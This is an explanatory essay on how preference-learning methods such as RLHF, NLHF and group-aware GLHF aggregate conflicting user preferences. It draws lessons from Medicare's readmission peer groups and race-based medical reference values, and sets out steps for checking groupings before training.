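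Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) approaches this limit as the number of comparisons grows. It treats training as a game instead of assigning scores to responses. Two players each choose a policy, and a player wins if a user prefers their policy's response. NLHF looks for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. That policy always gives the response that wins a majority against each of the others, if there is one, and mixes responses when preferences form a cycle.

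Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a single reward model and then trains the language model on its scores. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the limit, and Gölz and colleagues could only show that it grows no faster than β². When training is also constrained to keep the model close to the one it started from, as is common, NLHF retains its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, or be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently. DPO has the same problem in their analysis. Many pipelines pair the best-scoring response with the worst, so their pairs aren't independent, although this doesn't prove that any particular pipeline comes close to the worst case.

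In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, an author of the earlier paper) dispute the more alarming part of this result. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the starting model would give. Without a mismatch, the distortion of their version of RLHF, which also clips extreme rewards, grows only in proportion to β, as the best possible guarantee does. With a mismatch, it grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the starting model. If a response makes up 20% of the data but the starting model gives it 1% of the time, that ratio is 20 and its natural logarithm is about 3.

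This convincingly answers the claim that RLHF fails whenever people disagree, and it gives developers something to check. In the LLM-jp-4 pipeline, the model in training wrote the responses, which should limit the mismatch before filtering. UltraFeedback's responses came from a pool of other models, so developers who use them have more reason to worry. But every method still loses what comparisons leave out.

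A distortion of 1 wouldn't protect minorities either. Answer X has the highest average welfare of the three in the first example, so a policy that always gave X would have a distortion of 1 but leave struggling readers with a welfare of 0.1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how the loss arises for individual participants and groups, not only in total.

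### Guarantees for many groups at once

The choice of weights matters much less if the company can tell its user groups apart, because it can give X to healthy users, Y to long-term patients and Z to struggling readers. Each group then gets its best available answer, and average welfare rises to 0.87, higher than any single answer achieves. But real groups overlap. A long-term patient who struggles to read belongs to two groups but receives one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most with very little data.

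Brodkey and colleagues designed a method, GLHF, that learns one policy with a guarantee for every group on a list. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each group has a "specialist", which is a set of probabilities for the available responses, and a weight.
2. A user gets a response from a weighted mixture of the specialists for all the groups they belong to.
3. When the user compares two responses, the method updates each of those specialists. Specialists whose advice would have done better than the mixture gain weight.
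4. The final policy is the average of the policies from all the rounds of training.

For each group, the resulting policy is close to one that no fixed mixture of responses can beat when that group's members are the judges. Its distortion within each group therefore approaches the formula above, which Gölz and colleagues proved only for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantee is therefore much better when the grouping brings together people who want the same thing.

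The required data grows as a group shrinks, because the error depends on the expected number of users from that group. Putting numbers into the guarantee for six groups and four responses, with 95% confidence, shows how much a company would need. The goal here is that members of the group should not prefer any fixed mixture to the learned policy by more than 55% to 45%:

| Group's share of users | Total comparisons needed |
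|---|---|
| 100% | 190,000 |
| 10% | 1.9 million |
| 1% | 20 million |

Adding more groups to the list raises these figures only slightly, because they depend only on the logarithm of the number of groups. The proof requires figures this large, but in practice the method worked with much smaller ones.

Brodkey and colleagues tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The method saw one simulated comparison per person, and other people's actual ratings served to measure welfare. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, together with the results of a second test, in which a language model playing various personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue:

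| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-served group got about 93% of its achievable welfare from GLHF and 78% from NLHF. Pouring coffee at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned a single policy for everyone. Those methods raised average welfare but left several groups worse off. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were false.

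Most of the improvement comes from knowing people's groups, since the same method without that information did little better than NLHF. However, the tests were favourable to the method. Brodkey and colleagues looked at a reserved part of the data before choosing the groups, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. They also used a handful of fixed responses to one question, which is much simpler than training a language model to write new ones.

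The guarantee covers only groups that someone named in advance, so it doesn't protect people with a rare need that nobody thought of. The system must also know which groups a user belongs to when it answers. An assistant with accounts may know a user's age, but the medication company's logs don't include how easily people read, so its assistant would have to ask, or guess and sometimes be wrong.

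Distortion also measures each group's result against the best available response for that group, so if all the responses are useless to struggling readers, the group still has a distortion close to 1. Brodkey and colleagues describe an alternative by Latham and Moharrami (2026), which maximises average welfare while guaranteeing protected groups a minimum level. With a minimum of 0.3 for struggling readers, the company in the first example would choose Y, and with 0.5 it would choose Z. At 0.7, none of the three answers would qualify, and the company would have to write a better one.

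## What hospital risk adjustment shows about grouping

Hospitals that treat sicker patients tend to have worse results, even if their care is just as good. Risk adjustment accounts for how difficult the cases were when comparing outcomes. The US government uses risk adjustment to decide how much to pay hospitals, and in 2018 it changed how it groups them. The rules and results are public, so researchers could work out which hospitals gained from the new groups and which lost.

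### How readmissions become a ratio

Medicare is the US federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since October 2012, its Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of discharge. The cut can reach 3%. The program now covers heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease, heart bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements.

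HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the current rules from an association of hospital finance staff, describes the calculation:

1. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of readmission at an average hospital, given their age, illnesses and other risks. The sum of these chances is the hospital's expected number of readmissions.
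2. The model then estimates each patient's chance of readmission at this particular hospital, given its record. The sum is the predicted number.
3. The predicted number divided by the expected number is the excess readmission ratio. A ratio above 1 means more readmissions than an average hospital would have with the same patients.

Here are two invented hospitals with 200 heart failure patients each:

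| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 15% risk | 120 | 160 |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 80 | 40 |
| Expected readmissions | 42 | 36 |
| Predicted readmissions | 42 | 42 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Both hospitals readmit 21% of their patients, but only Hospital B does worse than its patients' risks would suggest.

The predicted number is an estimate rather than the hospital's actual count of readmissions. The model uses partial pooling, so a hospital with few patients gets a ratio close to 1 unless its record is extreme. If a hospital treated 25 patients and readmitted 8 when the model expected 5, its ratio might be 1.1 instead of 1.6. This reduces the effect of bad luck on a small hospital's ratio, but it makes bad care there harder to detect.

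Someone has to decide which risks the model adjusts for. A new measure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, adjusts for age, other diseases, frailty and the severity of the infection. It leaves out complications that arise during the hospital stay (mediators) because the hospital may have caused them. None of the program's models adjusts for poverty, and that omission led to the 2018 change.

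### From one standard to five

At first, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, held every hospital to a ratio of 1.0. It penalised safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, most heavily. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* (Banerjee, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,915 hospitals. CMS penalised 72% of the safety-net hospitals in every one of the first four years, compared with 59% of the others. Yet the difference in readmissions was small. Before the program, safety-net hospitals readmitted 20.3% of heart attack patients and other hospitals readmitted 19.8%.

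A 2016 law required CMS to take patients' poverty into account. Since fiscal year 2019, the agency has divided hospitals into five peer groups of roughly equal size, based on the share of their Medicare patients who are dual-eligible. These patients also qualify for full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. For each condition, CMS compares a hospital's ratio with its peer group's median instead of with 1.0.

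Suppose the median ratio for heart failure is 0.98 in the group with the fewest dual-eligible patients and 1.04 in the group with the most:

| Hospital | Dual-eligible share | Ratio | Peer group median | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10% | 1.03 | 0.98 | Penalised | Penalised |
| South | 35% | 1.03 | 1.04 | Penalised | Not penalised |
| East | 10% | 0.99 | 0.98 | Not penalised | Penalised |

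North and South have the same ratio, but under the new rule only North loses money. East readmits fewer patients than the model predicts but now pays a penalty.

The penalty depends on how far the ratio exceeds the threshold and on the share of the hospital's Medicare income that comes from that condition. If heart failure brings in 10% of that income, North's penalty rises from 0.03 × 10% = 0.3% to 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, and South's falls from 0.3% to zero. CMS then multiplies all penalties by a single factor so that grouping the hospitals doesn't change the national total (DataGen, *Medicare IPPS Final Rule Payment Brief*, 2025). Hospitals with richer patients therefore pay for South's reduction.

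About half the hospitals in each group exceed the median for any given condition, however good their care becomes, and exceeding it for one condition is enough for a penalty. If results for four conditions were independent, about 94% of hospitals would be penalised. The real figure is lower because hospitals that do well on one condition tend to do well on others, and because CMS ignores conditions for which a hospital had fewer than 25 cases.

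### Which hospitals gained and lost

*Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method* (McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2019) applied both rules to the same readmissions, from July 2014 to June 2017. It covered the four medical conditions and left out surgery because too few hospitals had data on it.

| Hospitals | Number | Penalised under the old rule | Penalised under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
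| Most dual-eligible patients | 634 | 91.64% | 77.60% |
| Other four groups | 2,539 | 75.94% | 74.40% |
| All | 3,173 | 79.07% | 75.04% |

The new rule freed 217 hospitals from a penalty and imposed one on 89 others. Patient care was the same in both calculations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the grouping.

Under the new rule, the gap in penalty rates between the hospitals with the poorest patients and the rest shrank from 15.7 percentage points to 3.2. This follows almost automatically from the method. CMS compares hospitals only with their own group, so about half of every group must exceed the median for each condition, and the groups' penalty rates will be similar even if their quality of care differs. The narrower gap shows that the rule works as designed, but it isn't strong evidence that the rule is fairer, because it doesn't show how much of the old gap was unfair.

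The results for single conditions show the transfer more clearly. For heart failure, the number of penalised hospitals fell by 115 in the poorest-patient group and rose by 48 in the other four. For pneumonia, it fell by 90 in the poorest-patient group and rose by 64 in the others. Between 2018 and 2019, the median cut in actual payments fell from 0.46% to 0.28% in the poorest-patient group and rose from 0.32% to 0.35% elsewhere.

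The hospitals that escaped penalties were mostly small, with a median of 65 beds, compared with 176 for hospitals that both rules penalised. This is probably partly because partial pooling keeps small hospitals' ratios near 1, where a slight change in the threshold can decide whether they are penalised. McCarthy and colleagues warn that large urban safety-net hospitals remain at risk of disproportionate penalties, so the rule meant to help hospitals with poor patients did less for some of the best-known ones.

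### What dual eligibility measures

CMS wanted to group hospitals by their patients' poverty. It doesn't know patients' incomes or who has someone at home to look after them, but it does know who qualifies for Medicaid. *Outcomes after ischemic stroke for dual-eligible Medicare-Medicaid beneficiaries in the United States* points out that dual eligibility indicates more than a low income, since it also brings extra coverage, such as transport to appointments. It still found more readmissions among dual-eligible patients after adjusting for many other risks.

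Dual-eligible patients may also be sicker in ways that insurance claims don't record. Cher, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Medicaid Eligibility With Surgical Readmission Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, tested this with two sets of data on surgery in Michigan. One came from claims. The other was a clinical registry in which nurses had also recorded how independent each patient was and how risky the surgical team judged their condition to be. The table gives the difference in readmission rates between dual-eligible and other patients:

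| Data and adjustment | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claims: age, sex and type of operation | 3.2 points |
| Claims: the above and other illnesses | 2.2 points |
| Registry: age, sex and type of operation | 2.0 points |
| Registry: the above and other illnesses | 1.2 points |
| Registry: the above, independence and surgical risk | 0.6 points |

The last difference isn't statistically significant. Cher and colleagues suggest that dual eligibility may stand in for unrecorded illness instead of social disadvantage. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the registry had only 1,608 dual-eligible patients. The margin of error around the last figure runs from −1.0 to 2.2 points, so the true difference could be as large as the one in the claims data. Poverty can also make people frail. If frailty is one of the ways poverty leads to readmission, adjusting for it removes part of the effect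 of being poor.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If dual-eligible patients are simply sicker, CMS should collect better clinical data and add it to the model, which would help every hospital with frail patients. If poverty itself causes readmissions, the case for treating hospitals with poor patients differently is stronger.

Grouping by dual eligibility also leaves other distortions in place. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (2026) examined a distortion caused by Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many Medicare patients choose. Their members differ from other Medicare patients in ways the program's data didn't capture, so hospitals' ratios depended partly on how many local people had joined these plans. Peer groups didn't reduce this distortion, because the share of patients in private plans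 is only modestly correlated with the share who are dual-eligible. Correcting it would move about $297 million in penalties between hospitals each year.

The medication company would face the same problem if it used spelling mistakes to identify people who struggle to read. Its group would include hurried typists and people writing in a second language, and would miss poor readers who dictate their questions.

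### Five groups and four cut-offs

For fiscal year 2019, the boundaries between the peer groups were at dual-eligible shares of about 13.7%, 18.4%, 23.2% and 31.0%. These boundaries come from dividing hospitals into fifths, not from any finding that readmission risk changes at those points.

A single patient can move a hospital near a boundary into a different group. A hospital with 1,000 Medicare patients belongs to the fourth group if 309 of them are dual-eligible and to the fifth if 310 are. If the median ratios of these groups are 1.01 and 1.04, a hospital with a ratio of 1.03 pays a penalty in the fourth group but not in the fifth. A hospital could also change groups without any change in its own patients, because the boundaries depend on the share of dual-eligible patients at other hospitals.

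The groups also differ in width. The second spans less than 5 percentage points, while the fifth includes every hospital above 31%. A hospital where a third of patients are dual-eligible therefore has the same threshold as one where three-quarters are, although the hospital with more of these patients probably has a much harder task.

More groups would reduce this problem but make each median less reliable. Suppose the ratios in a group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. With 634 hospitals in the group, chance moves the median by up to about 0.008 in either direction. With 50 groups of about 63 hospitals, the figure is 0.025, enough to decide many penalties. If every hospital had its own group, each would match its own median, and CMS could never penalise any of them. The number of groups therefore determines how much of the difference between hospitals can affect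 penalties.

CMS could avoid boundaries by setting a threshold that rises smoothly with the dual-eligible share, so that one extra patient would make almost no difference. But someone would still have to make the same judgment, less visibly, when deciding how steeply the threshold should rise.

### The dispute over adjusting for poverty

Supporters of adjustment argue that hospitals can't control whether a patient has stable housing or a relative who can collect a prescription. They say a single standard penalises hospitals for these circumstances, takes money from those whose patients need the most help, and could give hospitals a reason to avoid poor patients. *Evaluating How Safety-Net Hospitals Are Identified* summarises a review that the US health department sent to Congress in 2016. According to the summary, nearly all types of providers that serve disadvantaged patients were more likely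 to incur penalties or miss bonuses in all nine Medicare payment programs examined, not just the one for readmissions.

One of the nine programs, which penalises hospital-acquired conditions such as infections, still doesn't adjust for poverty. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* found that safety-net hospitals had a 41% higher risk of a penalty. That figure alone can't show whether the program is unfair, because hospital-acquired infections depend less on patients' home lives than readmissions do.

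Opponents reply that peer groups set a lower standard for hospitals with poor patients. In the earlier example, South can have 3% more readmissions than an average hospital would and still escape a penalty, even if rushed discharges caused the excess. There is good evidence that hospitals themselves affect readmissions. McCarthy and colleagues describe a 2017 study of patients who stayed at two different hospitals for similar diagnoses, one among the best quarter for readmissions and one among the worst. The same patients were readmitted more often after staying at the worse hospital, so their own circumstances can't explain the whole difference. But the study doesn't show that hospitals with poor patients tend to be the worse ones.

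Banerjee and colleagues provide some support for a single standard. Between 2009–2010 and 2014–2016, heart attack readmissions fell by 2.7 points at safety-net hospitals and 2.6 at others. Pneumonia readmissions fell by 0.23 points more at safety-net hospitals than at others. Safety-net hospitals made these improvements under a rule that penalised them more often, although the study can't show how much the penalties contributed or what the hospitals spent or gave up to improve.

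Part of the dispute is about method, and a hypothetical example shows how CMS could adjust for patients' poverty without excusing poor care. Suppose a typical hospital readmits 24% of its dual-eligible patients and 20% of the rest. Half of Hospital P's patients are dual-eligible, and it readmits 26% of them and 22% of the rest. Only a tenth of Hospital R's patients are dual-eligible, and its readmission rates are typical for both groups.

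| | Dual-eligible share | Dual-eligible readmitted | Others readmitted | All readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital P | 50% | 26% | 22% | 24.0% |
| Hospital R | 10% | 24% | 20% | 20.4% |

P's overall rate is 3.6 points higher than R's. If P had matched R's rate for each kind of patient, its overall rate would have been 22%, so patient mix explains 1.6 points and P's own results explain the other 2. Comparing P only with its peer group can adjust away all 3.6 points if most hospitals like P have the same problem. Adding dual eligibility to the patient-level model and estimating its effect within hospitals would adjust away only the 1.6 points due to patient mix.

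This method has weaknesses too. Every hospital might treat its poor patients worse, and the typical 4-point gap would then be partly a failure of care. Adjusting for individual patients may also change very little. When Cher and colleagues added dual eligibility to the model based on claims, only 6 of 61 hospitals moved by more than one place in the ranking. That study covered surgical patients in one state, but national figures were similar, with a median change of about one percentile.

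A third option is to leave the measure alone and change the payment. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes a proposal for doctors in California under which practices with many poor patients would have their payments adjusted after their quality scores were calculated. The readmissions program already partly separates the measure from the payment. CMS publishes each hospital's risk-adjusted readmission rates for patients, and peer groups affect only the penalty. A hospital can therefore avoid a penalty and still have a poor published rate.

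### Whether patients were better off

Money for hospitals is only useful here if it leads to better care. Chaiyachati, Qi and Werner (2018), in *Changes to Racial Disparities in Readmission Rates*, examined 58 million hospital stays from 2007 to 2015, before peer groups existed. The table shows how much higher the readmission rate was for Black patients than for white patients, after adjustment for risk:

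| Date | Safety-net hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2007 | 1.05 points | 1.04 points |
| Late 2012, when penalties began | 0.19 points | 0.70 points |
| Late 2015 | 0.66 points | 0.77 points |

The gap in safety-net hospitals had almost closed when the penalties began, and then it reopened. The widening came from conditions the program didn't cover, which fits the concern that penalised hospitals moved scarce staff and money towards the conditions it did cover. But the gap had narrowed fastest between 2010 and 2012, when hospitals already knew penalties were coming. The threat of penalties may have narrowed the gap and the penalties themselves may have widened it, or something else may have caused both changes. All the hospitals were subject to the program, so the study had no comparison group outside it.

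No published study seems to have tested whether peer groups made patients fare better or worse, though McCarthy and colleagues called for such research in 2019. The argument that relief from penalties improves care for poor patients and the argument that a lower standard makes care worse are therefore both plausible but untested.

### The 2026 and 2027 payment rules

CMS has kept the five peer groups. For fiscal year 2026, Becker's Hospital Review (2025) reported an average penalty of 0.33% for hospitals with the highest share of dual-eligible patients and 0.35% for those with the lowest. For fiscal year 2027, HFMA estimates that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals, or 83%, will receive penalties. The penalties will cost them 0.48% of their Medicare payments.

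CMS has changed the data behind the ratios more than it has changed the groups. From fiscal year 2027, the ratios include patients in Medicare Advantage plans, who now make up more than half of Medicare enrollees. CMS also shortened the data period from three years to two. Including Medicare Advantage patients should reduce the distortion that private plans caused, but it could also move hospitals across the median for reasons unrelated to their care.

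Sepsis will become the seventh condition to count towards penalties in fiscal year 2030, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Hospitals will first receive two years of confidential reports showing what they would have paid. CMS had proposed to start a year earlier, with one year of reports, but hospitals objected that they needed more time to understand how the measure would handle complex patients.

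In its 2024 rule, CMS adopted a different approach to poverty for Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing program. The program withholds 2% of hospitals' basic payments, about $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2027, and redistributes the money according to quality scores. The new Health Equity Adjustment would have given bonus points to hospitals that scored well and also treated many dual-eligible patients. DataGen reports that CMS removed the adjustment from fiscal year 2026, the first year it was due to apply, so it never affected a payment.

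The Health Equity Adjustment and the peer groups both favoured hospitals with poor patients. A hospital in the fifth peer group benefits from a higher threshold even if its care is mediocre. The Health Equity Adjustment's bonus would have gone only to hospitals that scored well by the national standard. This avoided the main objection to peer groups, but the bonus would have done little for a struggling hospital that needed money to improve.

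CMS still adjusts for poverty in a newer program that holds hospitals responsible for the cost of certain operations. The same 2026 rule kept that program's economic risk factor and replaced only the neighbourhood deprivation index it uses. Medicare therefore has several policies on adjusting for poverty in force at once.

### Race-specific reference values in medicine

Doctors have also compared patients only with members of their own group. A lung test measures how much air a person can blow out, and doctors compare the result with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. For decades, many laboratories also used different expected values for different races. Suppose a white man and a Black man of the same age and height each blow out 3.2 litres, and their expected values are 4.0 and 3.4 litres respectively. The white man's result is 80% of his expected value and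 the Black man's is 94%, so the Black man is less likely to receive a diagnosis or disability benefits.

The expected values were based on healthy people of each race, but polluted air and childhood poverty can reduce lung function without causing obvious illness. Separate standards may therefore have treated some of that damage as normal. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of reference values for everyone.

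Removing a racial adjustment from kidney tests can change when a patient qualifies to start building up waiting time for a transplant. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A 2009 equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher measured function at the same creatinine level. In the United States, an adult can start building up waiting time once the estimate falls to 20. A result that would have been 18 for anyone else was 20.9 for a Black patient, who had to get sicker to qualify.

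In 2021 a joint task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that did not include race. The US transplant network then required hospitals to recalculate waiting times for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. By March 2024, more than 14,000 of them had received credit for extra waiting time, about two years on average, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing.

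The single equation also has a drawback, which is again a problem of calibration. In its developers' test data, it underestimated kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in others, by a little under 4 units in each case. Such errors can affect drug doses, and which error is worse depends on whether the doctor is choosing a dose or deciding who can join a waiting list.

### What carries over to preference data

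If the medication company compares hesitant writers' answers only with each other, it does for its assistant what CMS did for South by changing peer groups. The 30-point gap between fluent and hesitant writers disappears. As with the hospitals, similar results across groups would come from the method and would not be evidence of equal service.

But the company has less evidence than CMS. The 2017 study could separate the effects of patients from those of hospitals because the same people had stayed at more than one hospital. The company has only one assistant, so it can't tell from its logs whether hesitant writers are hard to satisfy or this assistant serves them badly. To find out, it would have to give the same hesitant questions to other assistants, or have experts answer some of them, and see whether the gap remained.

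Sorting hospitals into peer groups changes their payments but not their published readmission rates. But in a preference pipeline, the model learns from the grouped comparison, and the company may keep no other record of the difference between groups.

Hospitals can also see how CMS judges them. They know the rule that forms the peer groups, they can review and correct their results before the penalties become final, and CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) links to every hospital's payment factor. They can comment on new rules, and the delay to the sepsis measure shows that their comments can have an effect. A user of the medication assistant doesn't know that the company has put their question in a group, and has no way to object. The groups may not have names, and they can change each time the company runs its clustering software.

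Users are more like the patients in this system than the hospitals, and patients have fewer rights in it. Nobody asks a dual-eligible patient whether their hospital should have a higher threshold. Patients do have two protections: they can look up their hospital's readmission rate and perhaps choose another hospital, and the agency that sets the standard doesn't run the hospitals that have to meet it. The medication company, by contrast, builds the assistant, forms the groups and decides what counts as a good result in each, so a lower standard for hesitant writers also makes its product look better.

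## Checking a grouping before training on it

Since users can't object to the groups, the medication company has to find its own mistakes. It can do most of this in six steps before training the full model.

### Step 1: Record what each group is for

For every variable that forms the groups, the company writes down the reason for using it, its assumed causal role, and which people with different needs end up together. Three entries might look like this:

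| Variable | Reason | Assumed causal role | Who is merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine named in the question | Answers about one drug are comparable | Confounder | People who take warfarin and healthy users |
| Fluency of the question | Unclear questions are harder to answer | Confounder | Poor readers, hurried typists and second-language writers |
| Length of the whole conversation | Long conversations go worse | Mediator | People who needed more help and people who got a confusing answer |

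The causal rule excludes conversation length because the answer affects it. Fluency passes the rule, but the last column shows that the fluency group includes people with quite different needs.

A written record also exposes choices that nobody noticed making. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, point out that developers make some decisions without considering an alternative, such as taking the logarithm of income because it is common practice. Developers may not recognise others as decisions.

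Clustering software outputs groups without reasons, so someone has to read the questions in each one. The questions nearest a cluster's centre will usually look alike. The 20 furthest from the centre are more informative, because they are more likely to come from people whom k-means put in the wrong cluster.

This step catches mediators and careless merging, but not a wrong assumption about causes or a need that users don't mention in their questions.

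### Step 2: Count the pairs that change direction

Next, the company rebuilds the data under a second grouping that it could also defend. Suppose it has 1,000 questions and makes one preference pair for each, preferring whichever style won in that question's stratum. It groups the questions by medicine, then starts again and groups them by risk. A pair changes direction if the brief answer is preferred in one version and the detailed answer in the other. In this example, 60 of the questions come from people who take blood thinners:

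| Pairs | Number | Changed direction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About blood thinners | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| All others | 940 | 75 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

The choice of grouping determines three-quarters of the pairs about blood thinners, but an engineer who saw only the overall 12% might conclude that it hardly matters. A rarer need would be even harder to see. If only 6 of the 1,000 pairs were about blood thinners, the same 75% rate would raise the overall figure from 8.0% to 8.4%.

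The table requires someone to have labelled the questions about blood thinners. Without labels, the company can read some of the pairs that changed. In a random sample of 20 changed pairs, seven or eight would be about blood thinners, compared with about one in a sample of 20 from the whole dataset. Reading them could reveal a need that nobody had listed.

Some pairs will change by chance, because clustering software often starts from random positions. The company can measure this by running the same grouping twice. If 7% of pairs change between identical runs, chance could explain most of the 8% in the table, but not the 75%. Pairs that a filter removes from one version need to be counted separately.

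Real data can be just as sensitive to a choice about whose judgments to include. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the annotators whose answers were least consistent, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Like the 12% in the example, that figure doesn't show whether the changes were concentrated among particular people.

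A high rate of change shows that the choice of grouping matters, but not which grouping is right. A low rate doesn't prove that the groupings are safe, because two groupings that merge the same minority with the same majority will treat that minority the same way.

### Step 3: Compare pooled and within-stratum rankings

The company then ranks the styles twice, once over all cases and once within strata. In the medication logs, the two rankings put different styles first. When that happens, the company uses the causal role recorded in step 1 to choose between the rankings.

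If different styles win in different strata, the company should work out what mix of questions would change the overall winner. Suppose detailed answers lead by 10 points on complicated questions and trail by 5 on routine ones. They win overall if more than a third of the questions are complicated. If the actual share is 35%, a small change in who uses the assistant could reverse the result.

The company should also save each stratum's average score before the within-stratum ranking discards it. Otherwise it will have no record of a gap such as the 30 points between fluent and hesitant writers.

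This step detects differences in the mix of cases. But both rankings use the same logs, so they can agree and still be wrong because of an unrecorded confounder.

### Step 4: Look for lasting disagreement inside a stratum

If the company knows which comparisons came from the same user, it can look for people in a stratum who consistently want different things.

In the earlier example, detailed answers won 54.5% of comparisons, although a tenth of the users chose the brief answer 95% of the time. Suppose 200 users from that stratum each make four comparisons. If every user chose the detailed answer 54.5% of the time, about 9 people would choose the brief answer all four times. With the example's mix of two groups, about 21 would. The company still wouldn't know why those people wanted brief answers, but it would know that one ranking doesn't suit everyone.

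Distributional preference learning can flag such a stratum even if the company can't link comparisons to users. But comparisons don't include people's reasons for their choices. *Democratic ICAI* describes a method in which simulated personas debate each choice and propose competing reasons for it. The company could use these reasons to decide what to ask the 21 users, but it would still need to ask them.

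Outsiders can rarely make this check. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on learning from human feedback, most of which didn't report in their methods sections how much annotators agreed. Even with full records, the check leaves out anyone who never rates an answer.

### Step 5: Test cases written for rare needs

A failure that affects few users barely changes the average. If 2% of users have a particular need, and the share of them who get a safe answer falls from 90% to 40%, the overall share of safe answers drops by only one percentage point. A random sample of 500 questions would include only about ten from these users. The company could instead write 200 test cases for this need, which would measure the rate of safe answers to within about 7 points.

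The most useful cases are pairs that differ by a single fact, such as the same question about ibuprofen with and without a mention of warfarin. A pharmacist should decide in advance what each answer must contain, because users can't tell that a warning is missing if they have never heard of it. The company can run the cases through its pipeline before training and check whether the preferred answers include the warnings.

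Some cases should combine needs, because testing each need separately can miss failures that appear only when they occur together. For example, a case could involve a person who takes warfarin and reads with difficulty. Developers can get ideas for cases from pharmacists, complaints and the pairs that changed in step 2. Needs that none of these sources reveal will go untested. The cases also lose their value if developers keep adjusting the groups until the assistant passes.

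### Step 6: Train small models on two groupings

Different preference pairs don't always produce different behaviour, so the last step is a trial. As He and colleagues did, the company would change one thing at a time. It would train the same small model on both versions of its data, with the same prompts and number of updates. It would repeat each run from different random starting points. Here are some invented results for the warfarin cases:

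| Grouping | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By medicine | 58% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| By risk | 75% | 70% | 74% | 73% |

Runs on the same data differ by up to 6 points, so comparing a single run of each could have been misleading. The 12-point gap between the averages is less likely to be due to this variation.

A trial on a small model can reveal effects that the pair counts understate, because a small majority of pairs favoring one behavior can train a model to show it almost every time. A trial can also miss problems, because a small model may not know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together and so fail the cases under both groupings, while the full model would fail under only one.

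### Multiverse analysis

Two groupings are a small sample of the reasonable ones. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. With two embedding models, three numbers of clusters and two values of κ, the company would build 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 datasets and see which pairs depend on these choices.

Simson and colleagues applied the method to models that predict who in the United States has public health insurance. Nine design choices produced 61,440 versions, which they scored on how much error rates differed between racial groups, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference). The scores covered the whole range and correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19).

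They then kept each model fixed and tested it in 28 ways. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. One model scored 0.64 on the original test and a perfect 0 on another. Combining all the minorities into one group tended to hide unequal treatment.

Some of this variation is probably noise. When the groups were separate, the score was the largest gap between any two of them, and the smallest group made up only 0.01% of the data, so a few people could change the score a lot. Even so, a company that chooses its test groups after seeing the results could make an unfair assistant look fair.

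Grouping choices belong in the same multiverse analysis only if they are used to estimate the same quantity. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analyses that are defensible on their own from analyses that are interchangeable. A pooled ranking and a ranking within levels of conversation length may both be defensible, but the first estimates the whole effect of an answer's style and the second leaves out part of it, so a difference between them doesn't reflect uncertainty about a single result.

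If brief answers win in 9 of 12 versions of the grouping, that doesn't mean they have a 75% chance of being right, because the company could raise the count by adding more versions that merge the same minority.

The results therefore depend on who draws up the list. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe two teams that analysed the same data on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team included many measures and found only a small association. The other disputed some of those choices, looked at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association. Rohrer and colleagues value multiverse analysis mainly for reflection and criticism, and warn against taking it too seriously.

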